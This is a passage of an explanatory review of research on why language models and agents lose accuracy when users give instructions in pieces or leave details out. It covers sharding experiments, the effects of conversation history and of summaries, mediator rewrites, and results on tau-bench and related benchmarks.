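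The real results were closer to the second case. Aptitude fell by about 15% from the full to the sharded condition, while unreliability rose by 112%. On a typical sharded instruction, good runs scored about 50 points higher than bad ones. The more capable models were also more reliable when given full instructions, but all 15 models were about equally unreliable in the sharded condition.

A small loss of aptitude can accompany a large fall in success rate, because four of the six tasks score answers only as right or wrong. If a model solves such an instruction on seven runs out of ten, its 90th percentile score is 100 and its 10th is 0. If its success rate falls by more than half, to three runs out of ten, the percentiles are still 100 and 0. Aptitude, like pass@k, is therefore a poor guide for someone making a single booking, and the fall in the average score is a better one.

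### Changes that helped little

Receiving one small fact at a time may seem artificial, so Laban and colleagues took 31 instructions with eight pieces each and regrouped the pieces into two to eight messages. GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 19 points with the whole instruction to 49 points with two messages. The researchers conclude that using more than two messages makes little further difference. That fits GPT-4o-mini's results, but GPT-4o's unreliability kept rising, to 71 points with eight messages. The instructions were also unusually complicated, since the average one in the study has three to five pieces, so a simple dinner request split into two messages might cause less trouble.

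Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words, greatly reduced unreliability only when the full instructions came in a single message. In that case, lowering it from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 points. With sharded instructions, unreliability was about 30 points even when both the model and the simulated user ran at temperature 0. In practice, models' replies still vary slightly at that setting, and one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

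The researchers also told GPT-4o that the user might leave things out and that it could ask for clarification. Its average score over four tasks rose from 59.1 to 60.2. It improved by almost seven points on Python functions but fell by six on API calls, the task most like an agent's. A general reminder to ask therefore helps little, at least for this model.

Repeating the user's information worked better. On the same four tasks, GPT-4o averaged 93.0 with full instructions and 59.1 with sharded ones. It scored 65.3 in the snowball condition, closing 18% of the gap, and 76.6 in the recap condition, closing about half. The recap has an unfair advantage, because the user must know that the conversation is about to end and also tells the model that its earlier answers were wrong. Even so, GPT-4o scored well below the 90.9 it reached when given the same list in a fresh conversation. The last message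 contained everything the model needed, so something earlier in the conversation was still lowering its score, possibly its own replies or its first reading of what the user wanted.

In the transcripts of Python and arithmetic tasks, models averaged 30.9 when they first attempted an answer in the opening fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. Models also have more information later in the conversation, so this comparison doesn't prove that answering early causes the failure. But the effects of early answers seem to last. Correct Python programs from sharded conversations were 27% longer than correct programs from full instructions, perhaps because the models kept code they had written for requirements the user never had.

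Models also made less use of information from the middle of the conversation. In summaries written on the eighth turn, 20% of the citations were to documents from the latest turn and 13% to documents from the first, but only 8% to those from the second or third. An assistant with the same pattern might act on the user's first request, for a dinner, and the latest change, moving it to Saturday, but miss a message in between saying that one guest can't eat nuts.

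Gradual delivery did no harm when the model could deal with each piece separately. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a German document about as well when given two new sentences per turn as when given the whole text at once. Laban and colleagues expect losses mainly on complex tasks in which each new detail can change the entire answer. By that reasoning, a user who adds a taxi to a finished dinner booking gives the agent an easier problem than a user who mentions halfway through that a client is coming, since the client affects the room, the time and perhaps the restaurant.

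The simulated user is more helpful than many real ones. It states its aim at once, reveals something new on every turn, never changes its mind and has supplied every necessary detail by the end. Laban and colleagues therefore believe that their results understate the problem. But some features of the design may exaggerate it. A real user can answer three questions in one message and is likely to point out a wrong answer, whereas the simulated user rarely corrects the model and moves on to the next piece. The experiment can't show which of these biases is larger.

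### Newer models

Microsoft has published the code for these experiments as *Lost in Conversation*, and Laban's team has since returned to them with newer models. In tests of models from GPT-5 onward, the average accuracy loss was 33%, down from 39%, according to The Decoder's news report *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Provenance Brief (2026) mentions GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 in its February summary of the report. The models improved most on Python functions, where some lost only 10% to 20%.

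The improvement may be smaller than it looks because the baselines appear to differ. The Decoder describes the new comparison as sharded versus concatenated instructions, while the original 39% loss compares sharded instructions with full ones. Against concatenated instructions, the original loss was about 36%.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 627 of these instructions in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, before editing the models' earlier replies to study their influence. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap between full and sharded scores was 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 had the highest score with full instructions but not the smallest gap. Across the models, scores again fell by a large amount on API calls and database queries, and fell least on summaries.

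These gaps are differences in score, so comparing 0.137 with the earlier 39% does not show that the problem has shrunk by two thirds. The method also affects the size of the gap. GPT-4o's gap was about 28 points in Laban and colleagues' results and 19 points in Li and colleagues'. That nine-point difference is as large as the difference between the best and worst models in the later study, which ran every model at temperature 0 and scored only the final answer instead of the best attempt.

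Comparisons within a single study are safer. In Li and colleagues' results, GPT-5.6 Luna's gap is 29% smaller than that of GPT-4o, a much older OpenAI model. That is real progress, but the 2026 model still lost almost 14 points on questions where the only added difficulty was that the user gave details one by one.

### When the model has to look things up

An assistant often searches for information before it answers, and a partial request can produce a poor search. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, added search to the same design. They took 750 questions that require facts from more than one document and split each into conversational clues. They ran 1.5 million conversations with ten models, both without search and with seven search methods. They scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely its words matched the correct answer.

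When the search used all the user's messages so far, giving the task in pieces reduced the average score by 5.1 points (11.7%). When the search used only the latest message, the score fell by 7.1 points (16.3%). The loss again came mostly from inconsistency. When the search used all the messages, unreliability rose from 13.4 to 19.7 points (47%), while aptitude fell by only 1.9 points.

These losses are well below 39%, but search isn't the reason, because the models lost 17% without it. The questions have short factual answers, and Laban and colleagues had expected performance to fall less on such tasks than on those in which a model must write and rewrite something long.

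Handa and Azad used the concatenated condition to split the loss into two parts:

full − sharded = (full − concatenated) + (concatenated − sharded).

The first bracket shows the effect of rewording, and the second shows the effect of spreading the clues over several turns. Rewording lowered the score of BM25, a search method that matches words, by 11.7 points. Gradual delivery then raised the score by 5.2 points, because every turn triggered another search and so another chance to find the right document. HippoRAG, which has a language model pick out the names in a question before it searches, lost only 1.4 points with rewording but a further 3.4 with gradual delivery.

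Even when the models retrieved every necessary passage in both the full and the sharded version of a conversation, they scored 11.6 points lower on the sharded version. They failed to put together evidence that was spread over several turns.

Agents that search a memory module may face both difficulties. If the user says "dinner" on one turn and "someone from the Berlin office" on another, a search on either message alone may miss the rule about private rooms for clients. An agent that finds the rule must still connect it with a guest the user mentioned three messages earlier. This is an inference from similar search systems, because Handa and Azad tested document collections, not records about a person.

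The models differed widely. GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest scores in both conditions and lost 5.4 points on average when the search used all the messages. Gemma-4-31B, a smaller model from Google, lost only 0.7 points, but its unreliability nearly doubled. A user who asked it the same thing twice would be more likely to get two different answers, which a developer looking only at average scores could miss.

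### Removing details from long agent tasks

Giving an instruction in pieces, or sharding it, tests whether a model can use information that arrives late, because the user eventually volunteers every detail. In the dinner example, the user would mention the client on the third or fourth turn even if the agent never asked. In the long tasks used by Pu and colleagues, the request lacks a detail that the user doesn't volunteer later, so the agent has to find it, guess it or ask for it. These tasks test whether the agent notices that information is missing.

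The researchers began with tasks from three existing benchmarks. MCP-Atlas requires agents to use tools from many services, TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software company, and SWE-Bench Pro contains faults in real software projects. They kept only tasks on which leading models had already shown some competence.

A language model then looked for removable details of four kinds: the goal, the constraints on how to do the work, the inputs to use and the background context. The final test deletes one or two of these details from each task. In one payroll task, for example, the agent originally has to calculate every employee's total earnings from an attendance file and a list of salary rates. After the deletion, the agent still has both files and must produce a spreadsheet with a column for earnings, but the request no longer mentions a calculation.

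Deleting a detail from a task can turn it into a different task that is still clear. For example, a request for all users aged 18 to 34 becomes a request for all users if the age range is deleted. Pu and colleagues therefore had agents attempt each altered task several times, removed the tasks that had turned into new ones, and sorted the rest by result. A missing detail is "outcome-critical" if every attempt fails without it, "divergent" if results vary, and "benign" if the agents reliably succeed anyway. The final collection has 285 altered tasks.

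In one condition, agents could use a tool to question a simulated user, who knew the original task but disclosed only the missing details. The table shows average pass@3 over the four or five models tested on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Complete request | Detail missing | Detail missing, may ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 91% | 73% | 79% |

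Letting agents ask questions recovered 56% of the loss on MCP-Atlas, a third on SWE-Bench Pro and about a fifth on TheAgentCompany. Agents would do worse in every column with one attempt instead of three.

The size of the drop depends partly on how the researchers chose the tasks. They made half of the MCP-Atlas tasks outcome-critical, compared with 31 of the 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, so the table can't show how often everyday requests lack something essential. On the outcome-critical MCP-Atlas tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 100% when requests were complete, 14% when details were missing and 70% when details were missing but it could ask for them. The user had the answer every time, so most of the remaining failures reflect the agent not asking, asking badly or not using the answer.

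Models differed in how often they asked the user for missing details. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its attempts, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%, slightly above its rate with complete requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of attempts and did not improve, though it had started higher, at 79%. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Software projects contain code and tests that an agent can inspect, which may explain why some models rarely or never asked. Inspecting the project would help less if only the user knew the missing detail.

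Pu and colleagues had a language model judge the agents' questions, and the most common fault it found was packing several questions into one. Among attempts that included a question, the judge found that the agent had asked too little in about 26% of all cases and 48% of failures. This is a correlation and relies on one model's judgement of another, but it suggests that agents often stop asking before they have the information they need.

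Claude Sonnet 4.5 did change how many questions it asked when told how busy its user was. The researchers described the user as a busy executive, an available colleague or a supervisor sitting beside the agent and waiting to help. Across 300 attempts at MCP-Atlas tasks, it asked the executive 124 questions and the supervisor 266. With no such description, it asked 186.

| Description of the user | Questions | Gain in partial progress, in points |
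|---|---|---|
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 |
| None | 186 | 23.3 |
| Available colleague | 241 | 23.8 |
| Waiting supervisor | 266 | 25.6 |

The first 60 or so extra questions added almost seven points, and the next 80 added about two. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could evidently ask fewer questions of a user who disliked interruptions and still include some of its more useful ones. It also asked far more when told to, whereas the warning to GPT-4o had barely changed that model's results. The two experiments used different models, tasks and instructions, so it isn't clear which of these explains the contrast.

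Every missing detail in these tasks has one correct value, which the researchers copied from the original request. This makes scoring simple but leaves out personal preference. Two people could send the same message about dinner and need different restaurants. The simulated user also never changes an earlier answer, as someone might after learning that the client is vegetarian. The Decoder suggests that users who change their minds during a conversation would probably cause larger losses than Laban's team found.

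The agents in these experiments also have no user profile to give them another way of filling a gap in the request.

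## Controlled changes to the conversation: testing rival causes

When a user gives an instruction in pieces, the model can answer before it has the details, its own replies build up, it has more text to read, and each of the user's messages means little without the others. Any of these could lower the score. To find out which ones do, researchers have sorted finished conversations by what the model did, and have replayed conversations with one element changed.

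### Answering too soon

Laban and colleagues suspect that models go wrong by guessing missing details, writing a complete answer around those guesses, and then building on that answer when the real details arrive. For example, an agent asked to book "dinner for four on Friday" might draft a booking for 7 pm and keep that time even after the user mentions that one guest's plane lands at 7:30.

On Python functions and arithmetic problems, the advantage of answering late varied between models. GPT-4o averaged 36.0 when it gave its first full answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 90.4 when it gave it in the last fifth. For o3, the average rose from 21.0 to 68.0. But DeepSeek-R1 did best when it first answered 60% to 80% of the way through the conversation (66.4), and its average dropped to 50.2 when it answered later.

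The other four tasks don't allow this comparison, because models usually attempted an answer on the first turn. For the playlist request, that means writing API calls when the user has said only that the music should last 35 minutes.

The stopping rule may also skew the comparison. A conversation ends as soon as an answer is correct, so if the researchers measured progress against the conversation's actual length, a correct first attempt would always count as late.

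Comparing runs by reply length is fairer in one respect, because it holds the model and the instruction fixed. Laban and colleagues ranked each model's ten runs of an instruction by average reply length.

| Task | Score, two runs with the shortest replies | Score, two runs with the longest replies |
|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 55.3 | 42.5 |
| Database queries | 43.8 | 31.3 |
| API calls | 41.5 | 50.8 |
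| Arithmetic | 62.9 | 56.1 |
| Table captions | 25.0 | 21.8 |
| Summaries | 15.4 | 10.3 |

Long replies leave more room for assumptions, which the model may later treat as the user's requirements. But failure could also cause longer replies. Answers tend to grow with each attempt, and by the end of a sharded conversation they were 20% to 300% longer than answers to a full instruction. A conversation that goes badly runs for more turns, so its average reply would be longer even if length did no harm. And on API calls, the runs with the shortest replies did worst.

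These comparisons are all between conversations that happened to differ. A proper test would make the model wait before answering. The warning that told GPT-4o to expect missing details comes closest, and it added only about one point, but a model can ignore a warning. Other researchers have let the model answer at any point and then removed those answers from the conversation.

### Leaving out the agent's earlier replies

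Before each new reply, an agent's model normally rereads the agent's earlier messages, known as the assistant history. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this can cause harm. A user asked for code that grouped data with a method called UMAP, and three turns later asked the model to "use t-SNE instead", which is another method. The model carried over a setting from its UMAP code, which caused a bug in the new program. When the earlier reply was removed, the model wrote correct code.

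To see how often conversation history matters, the researchers took 350 real conversations of five to ten exchanges from two public collections of chatbot logs. Four models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, answered the users' messages given either the full history or a reduced one, and GPT-5 judged which reply was better. The table shows how many models replied about as well with the reduced history, with no significant loss or only a small one.

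| What the model saw | Models with comparable quality |
|---|---|
| User's messages and one-sentence summaries of the replies | 3 of 4 |
| The last exchange only | 3 of 4 |
| User's messages only | 1 of 4 |
| The current message only | 0 of 4 |

In the real conversations, the researchers counted 36% of users' messages as new requests that made sense on their own, so the model lost little by not seeing what came before. The history came from the logs, so other models had written most of the replies that the main experiment treated as the model's own. When the researchers used each model's own replies instead, showing it only the user's messages often worked about as well as showing it the full conversation.

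The sharded arithmetic problems are a stricter test because every message contributes to one answer. Removing the earlier replies recovered part of the lost accuracy on 103 of these problems. In some of the conversations this corrected, the model had invented a detail early on and carried it through several turns. In others, it had wrongly decided that the problem was impossible and kept to that conclusion.

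Li and colleagues ran the same kind of test on all six sharded tasks. They took 2,973 finished conversations, replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the last reply again. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.550 to 0.577, which closes only about 15% of the average gap between scores with full and sharded instructions.

The small average combines large effects in opposite directions. Scores rose by 0.223 on API calls, where all five models improved, and fell by 0.133 on Python functions, where four of the five did worse. They rose by 0.036 on database queries, which could be chance, and changed little on the other tasks. Across the tasks, DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.149, while the other four models improved. Python functions may have differed from API calls because a half-finished program contains work worth keeping, whereas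 a model can easily write an API call from scratch using the user's messages.

Deletion also tended to help more where the original gap was larger. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both measures subtract the same sharded score, so any chance error in that score would shift both in the same direction.

### Why deleting everything is a poor remedy

On the four tasks that Li and colleagues score as right or wrong, 595 conversations had failed and 1,329 had succeeded. Replacing the history turned 303 of the failures (50.9%) into successes and 195 of the successes (14.7%) into failures, raising the overall success rate from 69% to 75%.

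Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how well the agent was doing. If s is its success rate with the history in place, and the same two percentages apply, deletion changes the rate by

0.509 · (1 − s) − 0.147 · s,

which is positive only when s is below about 78%. An agent that succeeded 90% of the time would fall to 82%. A developer who could tell in advance which conversations were failing would delete the history only in those, but an agent that has misread its user seldom gets a signal that anything is wrong.

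Users also refer to what the agent has said. In one of Huang and colleagues' conversations, the user asks for references and then complains that "the second one" doesn't work. Similarly, if an agent offers three restaurants and the user picks the second, the agent can't tell which one to book if it sees only "Acknowledged" in place of its offer. An agent with tools also has reason to keep its history because that may be its only record of having already booked a table.

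A more careful remedy would remove only the harmful messages. To test whether such messages exist, Li and colleagues chose 237 conversations in which a model had done clearly worse with the sharded instruction than with the full one. They replaced one of the model's replies at a time with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages unchanged, and let the model rewrite its later replies. In 151 of the conversations (63.7%), at least one edit raised the final score. Averaged over conversations, 32% of the edits helped, 58% changed nothing and 11% did harm. An edit's position poorly predicted its effect, so a rule such as "drop the oldest replies" would not single out the harmful ones.

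The figure of 63.7% needs care, because the researchers picked conversations that had gone badly and then tried about six edits on each. Suppose the edits did nothing, but each rerun had a 15% chance of doing better by luck. Six independent reruns would then produce at least one improvement in

1 − 0.85⁶ ≈ 62%

of the conversations. Luck was certainly present. Li and colleagues repeated 60 of the edits that had shown the largest effects, and only 43 gave the same kind of result on all three runs, even at temperature 0.

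They therefore added an unedited replay, in which the model rewrites the same later replies but the suspect message stays unchanged. Across 219 edits to 40 of Qwen3-14B's conversations, the edited versions scored 0.085 higher on average than the unedited replays (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.154). The edited version scored higher in 57 cases, lower in 35 and the same in 127. This shows that some individual messages cause harm that rewriting the later replies alone would not repair.

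Replacing the whole history of those 40 conversations had a much larger effect. Scores were 0.358 higher than when the last reply was rewritten with the history intact, and all eight API conversations improved. After a single edit, the model can still read its other early replies and may repeat the old mistake in its new ones. The control covers one mid-sized model and conversations selected for poor results, so it confirms that history can cause failures but doesn't measure how often deleting history would turn a success into a failure.

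Identifying the harmful messages in advance is harder. Li and colleagues measured Qwen3-14B's internal attention to each message, but this did not distinguish the messages worth removing from those that made no difference. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to decide, turn by turn, whether to include GPT-5.2's earlier replies in its input. This preserved over 99% of the performance of always including them while using 87% of the text, so it saved money but did not improve the replies.

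### Condensing the history

Methods such as MT-OSC condense the history instead of deleting it, and how well this works depends on what the condensed version keeps. In the real conversations that Huang and colleagues studied, replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often worked better than keeping it in full, partly because models that saw their full replies tended to repeat them. The summaries also made the typical new reply about a quarter shorter.

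An ordinary summary helped much less on sharded tasks. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested one with GPT-4o-mini. The model's average score over four tasks rose only from 53.6 to 54.7, and its score on database queries fell from 52.5 to 44.9. Mem0, a memory system that stores facts about the user and retrieves them later, raised the average to 56.5. A summary of a conversation that has gone wrong may well preserve the mistake along with the facts, and a retrieved fact doesn't include how it relates to the others.

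### Length as a cause

Conversation length alone can't explain much of the original multi-turn drop. Many models struggle with long inputs whatever they contain, but most of the tasks that Laban and colleagues used fit within 8,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), and even the summary tasks needed fewer than 20,000.

Li and colleagues also tested whether deletion helps only because it shortens the conversation. In 264 conversations, they compared replacing the original reply with a single "Acknowledged" and replacing it with the same word repeated to the original length. The short version gained 0.069 and the long one 0.068, so the benefit came from removing the content. However, they matched length in words, not tokens, and a model can probably ignore a row of identical words more easily than real text.

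Huang and colleagues used more natural filler. They first had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 729 turns, and it flagged 14% as cases where GPT-5.2 had wrongly followed something from an earlier reply. Most often, GPT-5.2 had stuck to an old assumption or task when the user's latest message asked for something else. The researchers then replaced the earlier replies with Wikipedia passages or unrelated code of the same length, and all 96 errors of the three most common kinds disappeared. This result is less decisive than it looks, because removing a reply also removes any false fact that could carry over from it. The researchers also did not regenerate the flagged replies with the original history, so some of the errors might have disappeared even without the filler.

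Length is a more plausible cause of difficulty in larger projects. *FRONTALK* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) had models build websites from ten requests, given either in one message or over ten turns. A typical request adds a search bar or restyles a menu. A web-browsing agent then tested the finished site against a list of checks, and agreed with human judgements about 80% of the time. The table gives the percentage of checks passed and the share of features that worked when first built but not in the final site.

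| Model | One message | Ten turns | Features lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.2 | 75.0 | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o | 51.4 | 56.0 | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 67.0 | 62.5 | 15.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.5 | 45.5 | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.0 | 24.7 | 34.5% |

These conversations can exceed 100,000 tokens, yet two of the models did better over ten turns than with a single message. Each request was a usable piece of work on its own, which made the task easier to do in stages. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 also began well, but their scores fell steeply in later turns as the conversation grew.

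In a further test on 12 of the dialogues, with each output limited to 30,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4 passed 76.1% of the checks when it had all the requests at once and 42.0% over ten turns. Lowering the limit to 10,000 tokens raised the multi-turn score to 47.8%, even though the lower limit cut off 88% of the model's outputs. Shorter outputs make the conversation history shorter, so this suggests that the length of the history caused part of the drop in the multi-turn score.

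But the limit applies to what the model writes on each turn, so even with equal limits the model has more to read in the ten-turn conversation, which contains up to ten versions of the website. Shortening those versions also removes some of the model's earlier code, so the experiment changes content as well as length. Even so, shortening them closed only about a sixth of the gap. A clean test would pad the single message with irrelevant text until it was as long as the conversation.

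A more specific explanation for the lost features is that the model overlooks earlier requests when it rewrites code. In one dialogue, the model built a banner for the home page on the fifth turn, then left it out on the eighth when it rewrote the whole style file for another purpose. Repeating all the earlier requests on each turn cut the share of features GPT-4o lost from 21.4% to 6.3%. In the researchers' own method, AceCoder, an agent tries out the new site, checks it against every request so far and reports faults before the model rewrites it. This method cut the losses to 0.4% and raised the share of checks passed from 56.0% to 65.3%. When the agent checked only the latest request, the model still lost 16.1% of features.

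A personal assistant could make the same kind of mistake if it changed a reservation to Saturday by resubmitting the whole form and left out the note about a nut allergy. Comparing the saved booking with everything the user has asked for would catch the omission, however long the conversation was.

### Misreading what the user means

Liu and colleagues argue instead that when a user explains a task in fragments, models fail to work out which task the user means, rather than losing the ability to solve it. They also regard an early guess as sensible behaviour for a model that has learned to be helpful, since users dislike assistants that keep refusing to answer.

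They write the chance of a response R, given a conversation C, as

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) · P(I | C),

where the sum runs over the user's possible intents I. The first factor is the model's skill at carrying out a known intent, and the second is its success in inferring the intent. If only the second factor suffers in a long conversation, a separate program that states the intent clearly should restore performance.

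They built such a program, a language model they call a mediator, which reads the whole conversation and rewrites it as one complete request in the user's voice. The assistant then answers that request. Before the test, another model compares failed sharded conversations with successful full instructions, using five examples per task, and writes rules for the mediator. The table gives average scores across the Python function, database query, API call and arithmetic tasks, with five runs of each instruction.

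| Model | Full | Sharded | Sharded with mediator | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 57% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning version | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 | 62% |

(The paper prints an average of 92.7 for GPT-5.2 with full instructions, but its four task scores average 91.1.)

API calls improved the most, by 40 to 46 points. Python functions also improved, by 8 to 30 points, although Li and colleagues had found that deleting the history made performance on them worse. The studies used different models, but the contrast suggests that gathering the user's requirements into one message helps in a way that deletion alone does not. The gap between a model's best and worst runs on the same instruction also shrank, by 14 to 17 points.

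These gains are large, but they don't show that intent is the cause of the problem, because the mediator changes several things at once. It removes the assistant's earlier replies, puts scattered details together and interprets what they mean. One of its learned rules is to collect facts "provided exclusively by the user" and ignore the AI's responses. The assistant then receives something close to the concatenated list in Laban and colleagues' experiment, with which models kept 95% of their full score. A fair test of intent would compare the mediator with a plain list of the user's messages in a fresh conversation.

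Liu and colleagues also argue that increasing model size can't solve the problem, because the user has left out information that no model can recover. This is true of an opening request, since no model can tell from "Book dinner for four on Friday" whether a client is coming. But by the end of a sharded conversation, the user has supplied every detail, so missing information can't explain a wrong final answer.

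They also cite Laban and colleagues' results as showing that models of all sizes lose about 60% of their performance. That figure appears to be the share the models kept, and the loss was about 40%. A similar loss across models would not prove that better models can't reduce it. In Li and colleagues' tests, the gap was smaller for GPT-5.6 Luna than for GPT-4o.

The best reply to Liu and colleagues is that the same model has to calculate both factors in their equation, and inferring an intent from a conversation is as much a capability as writing a database query. A human assistant who could follow only complete written orders would lack an important skill, even if a colleague could turn conversations into such orders for them. Laban and colleagues also take this view, saying that models should handle multi-turn conversations without help from outside software.

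Liu and colleagues can still answer that the mediator receives no extra facts about the current task. If one language model can assemble the request and another can carry it out, current models have both skills, and the failure comes from asking one model to do both in a single reply. On that reading, the two sides disagree more about where to fix the problem than about what happens. They also disagree about whether training can close the gap, which needs training experiments to test.

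The mediator may also succeed partly because the simulated user is predictable. Under another of Liu and colleagues' example rules, the mediator assumes the user is unhappy with the last answer unless they have said they approve of it. That suits a simulated user who rarely comments on answers. But many real people say nothing when they are content, so an agent that followed this rule might reopen a booking that was already right.

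Rewriting the conversation can't supply information that the user never gave. *FRONTALK* includes a simulated user who answers direct questions but offers no other details. GPT-4o passed 23.9% of the checks with this user, compared with 56.0% with a user who made detailed requests. It passed 16.4% with a third user, who revealed preferences mainly by choosing among options that the model offered. All three users had the same number of turns, so asking questions left the model with fewer turns for building.

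### How the causes combine

Of the causes tested, the agent's own earlier messages have the strongest evidence against them, especially on API calls. Removing these messages helped all five models in Li and colleagues' study, and the controls for length and for a second try support the same conclusion. On Python functions, the earlier replies usually help more than they harm. In web development, models lose working features by overwriting them, and at least some models also perform worse as the conversation grows.

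Early answers are associated with lower scores on Python and arithmetic tasks, but no experiment has yet shown how much a model would gain by waiting. Rewriting the user's messages as one request helps on all four tasks Liu and colleagues tested, though their design can't separate the possible reasons.

These causes can act together, and one can lead to another. Suppose an agent answers the dinner request at once by proposing the usual Italian restaurant at eight, and the proposal stays in the conversation. When the user adds, "Someone from the Berlin office is joining," the agent may read this as a fifth guest at the table it chose, and miss that one of the four is a client who needs the private room. Each further exchange about that table adds text that supports the wrong plan. Waiting, deleting the proposal or restating the request could each prevent the mistake, so the success of one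 remedy does not rule out the other causes.

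## Simulated users: asking for missing details while using tools

The sharding experiments fix in advance what the user will reveal, and a wrong API call lowers the score but changes nothing else. Interactive benchmarks give the agent working tools and a simulated user who replies to whatever it writes, so an early mistake can alter both the data and the rest of the conversation. Because runs vary, causes are harder to isolate than in an experiment that changes one message at a time.

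### A return in τ-bench

Each task in Yao and colleagues' τ-bench has an instruction for the simulated user, a policy for the agent, a set of tools and a correct final database. In one retail instruction, reproduced on Steel.dev's *tau bench* page, the simulated user plays Aarav Sanchez, a patient and shy customer who wants to return a portable charger for website credit. Before confirming the return, he is supposed to decide to return a bookshelf and a cycling helmet too.

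The agent can look up and change orders, but the shop's policy requires it to get the customer's confirmation before processing a return. In a successful attempt, the user asks to return the charger, and the agent finds the order, describes the return and asks the user to confirm. The user then adds the other two items. The agent revises the return, asks for confirmation again and submits everything once the user agrees. The final database then matches the correct one, in which all three items are being returned for credit.

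An agent that skips the confirmation may submit a return for only the charger and fail, but it would have passed if that were all Aarav wanted to return.

The airline domain works the same way, with flights to book and change. The telecom domain consists of the phone repairs from Barres and colleagues' τ²-Bench.

### Where scores stand

*J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) translated these three domains into Japanese and reran the English version with recent models. The table gives the average success rate in English over three attempts at each of 50 airline, 114 retail and 114 telecom tasks, with corrected scoring.

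| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.3% | 81.3% | 85.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 87.3% | 80.7% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 86.7% | 88.9% | 98.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 80.0% | 82.5% | 88.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.3% | 85.7% | 92.7% |

Telecom scores are close to the maximum. Two models share the top score of 99.1% on Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom* leaderboard, and Claude Fable 5 scored 99.4% on the Japanese version. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited benchmarks using developers' published scores. Across the 25 models with reported telecom results, it found only about 11 points of room for improvement on average, giving more weight to more capable models.

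Airline has less room for improvement than its scores suggest, because some of its tasks are faulty. Yano and colleagues found that about a tenth of the airline and retail tasks either can't be solved by any agent or have more than one reasonable outcome. In some, the user has several payment cards and no instruction about which to use, so the agent has to pick one and passes only if its choice matches the reference solution. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 95.1% of its attempts at 41 sound airline tasks but only 27.8% of its attempts at six faulty ones. GLM-5.2 scored 94.3% and 33.3%, respectively. Airline is therefore nearly as close to its ceiling as telecom. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for this domain now bases its main results on a "clean" subset of the tasks.

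In retail, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2 both scored about 83% on 80 sound tasks, and Qwen3.5-397B scored 90%. The agents may not have caused all of their failures. Yano and colleagues used a language model to find the cause of GLM-5.2's 63 failed attempts at the Japanese retail tasks, and it attributed 36 to the simulated user and 23 to the agent. They think the simulated user follows its guidelines less faithfully in Japanese, so it probably causes a smaller share of the failures in English.

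The scoring correction matters most for small models. When a model gives an empty reply or a badly formed tool call, the original software treats it as a technical fault, retries the attempt up to three times and then leaves it out of the average. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, ended half of its airline attempts with empty replies, yet the software gave it 93.3%. Counting those attempts as failures cuts its score to 28.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores moved up or down by about three points at most, so the flaw doesn't explain why the leading models do so well.

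### The banking domain

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) added a harder domain, in which the agent handles customer support for a financial company. The policy, previously in the agent's instructions, is now spread over roughly 700 linked documents. The agent has to search them during the conversation to learn the rules and discover some of its tools.

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) reports that the best published success rate is around 25% on a single attempt at the 97 tasks. The best models still reached only about 40% when their instructions contained the key documents from the start, so finding the right document is only part of the difficulty.

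Scores have risen quickly since. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, later reported about 63 points of headroom, which implies a best score of about 37%. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* leaderboard now lists Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. These scores are about twice the early figure, but the models still fail in nearly half of all attempts.

Tablan and colleagues also tested whether an agent could learn from its failures. They let Claude Sonnet 5 attempt each task four times. After a failure, the agent received the correct sequence of actions and could save a rule to its memory. Its average success rose from 24.8% to 39.7%. An agent that failed as often on its first attempts but used every correction perfectly would have averaged about 81%. Part of the shortfall may come from the memory, since the agent could save only one short rule per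 attempt and had to search for it later.

In banking, most of the information the agent lacks is in the company's documents, so we can learn little from these failures about whether it asks the user the right questions. Testing that takes requests that deliberately leave out details the agent needs.

### Vague requests with follow-ups

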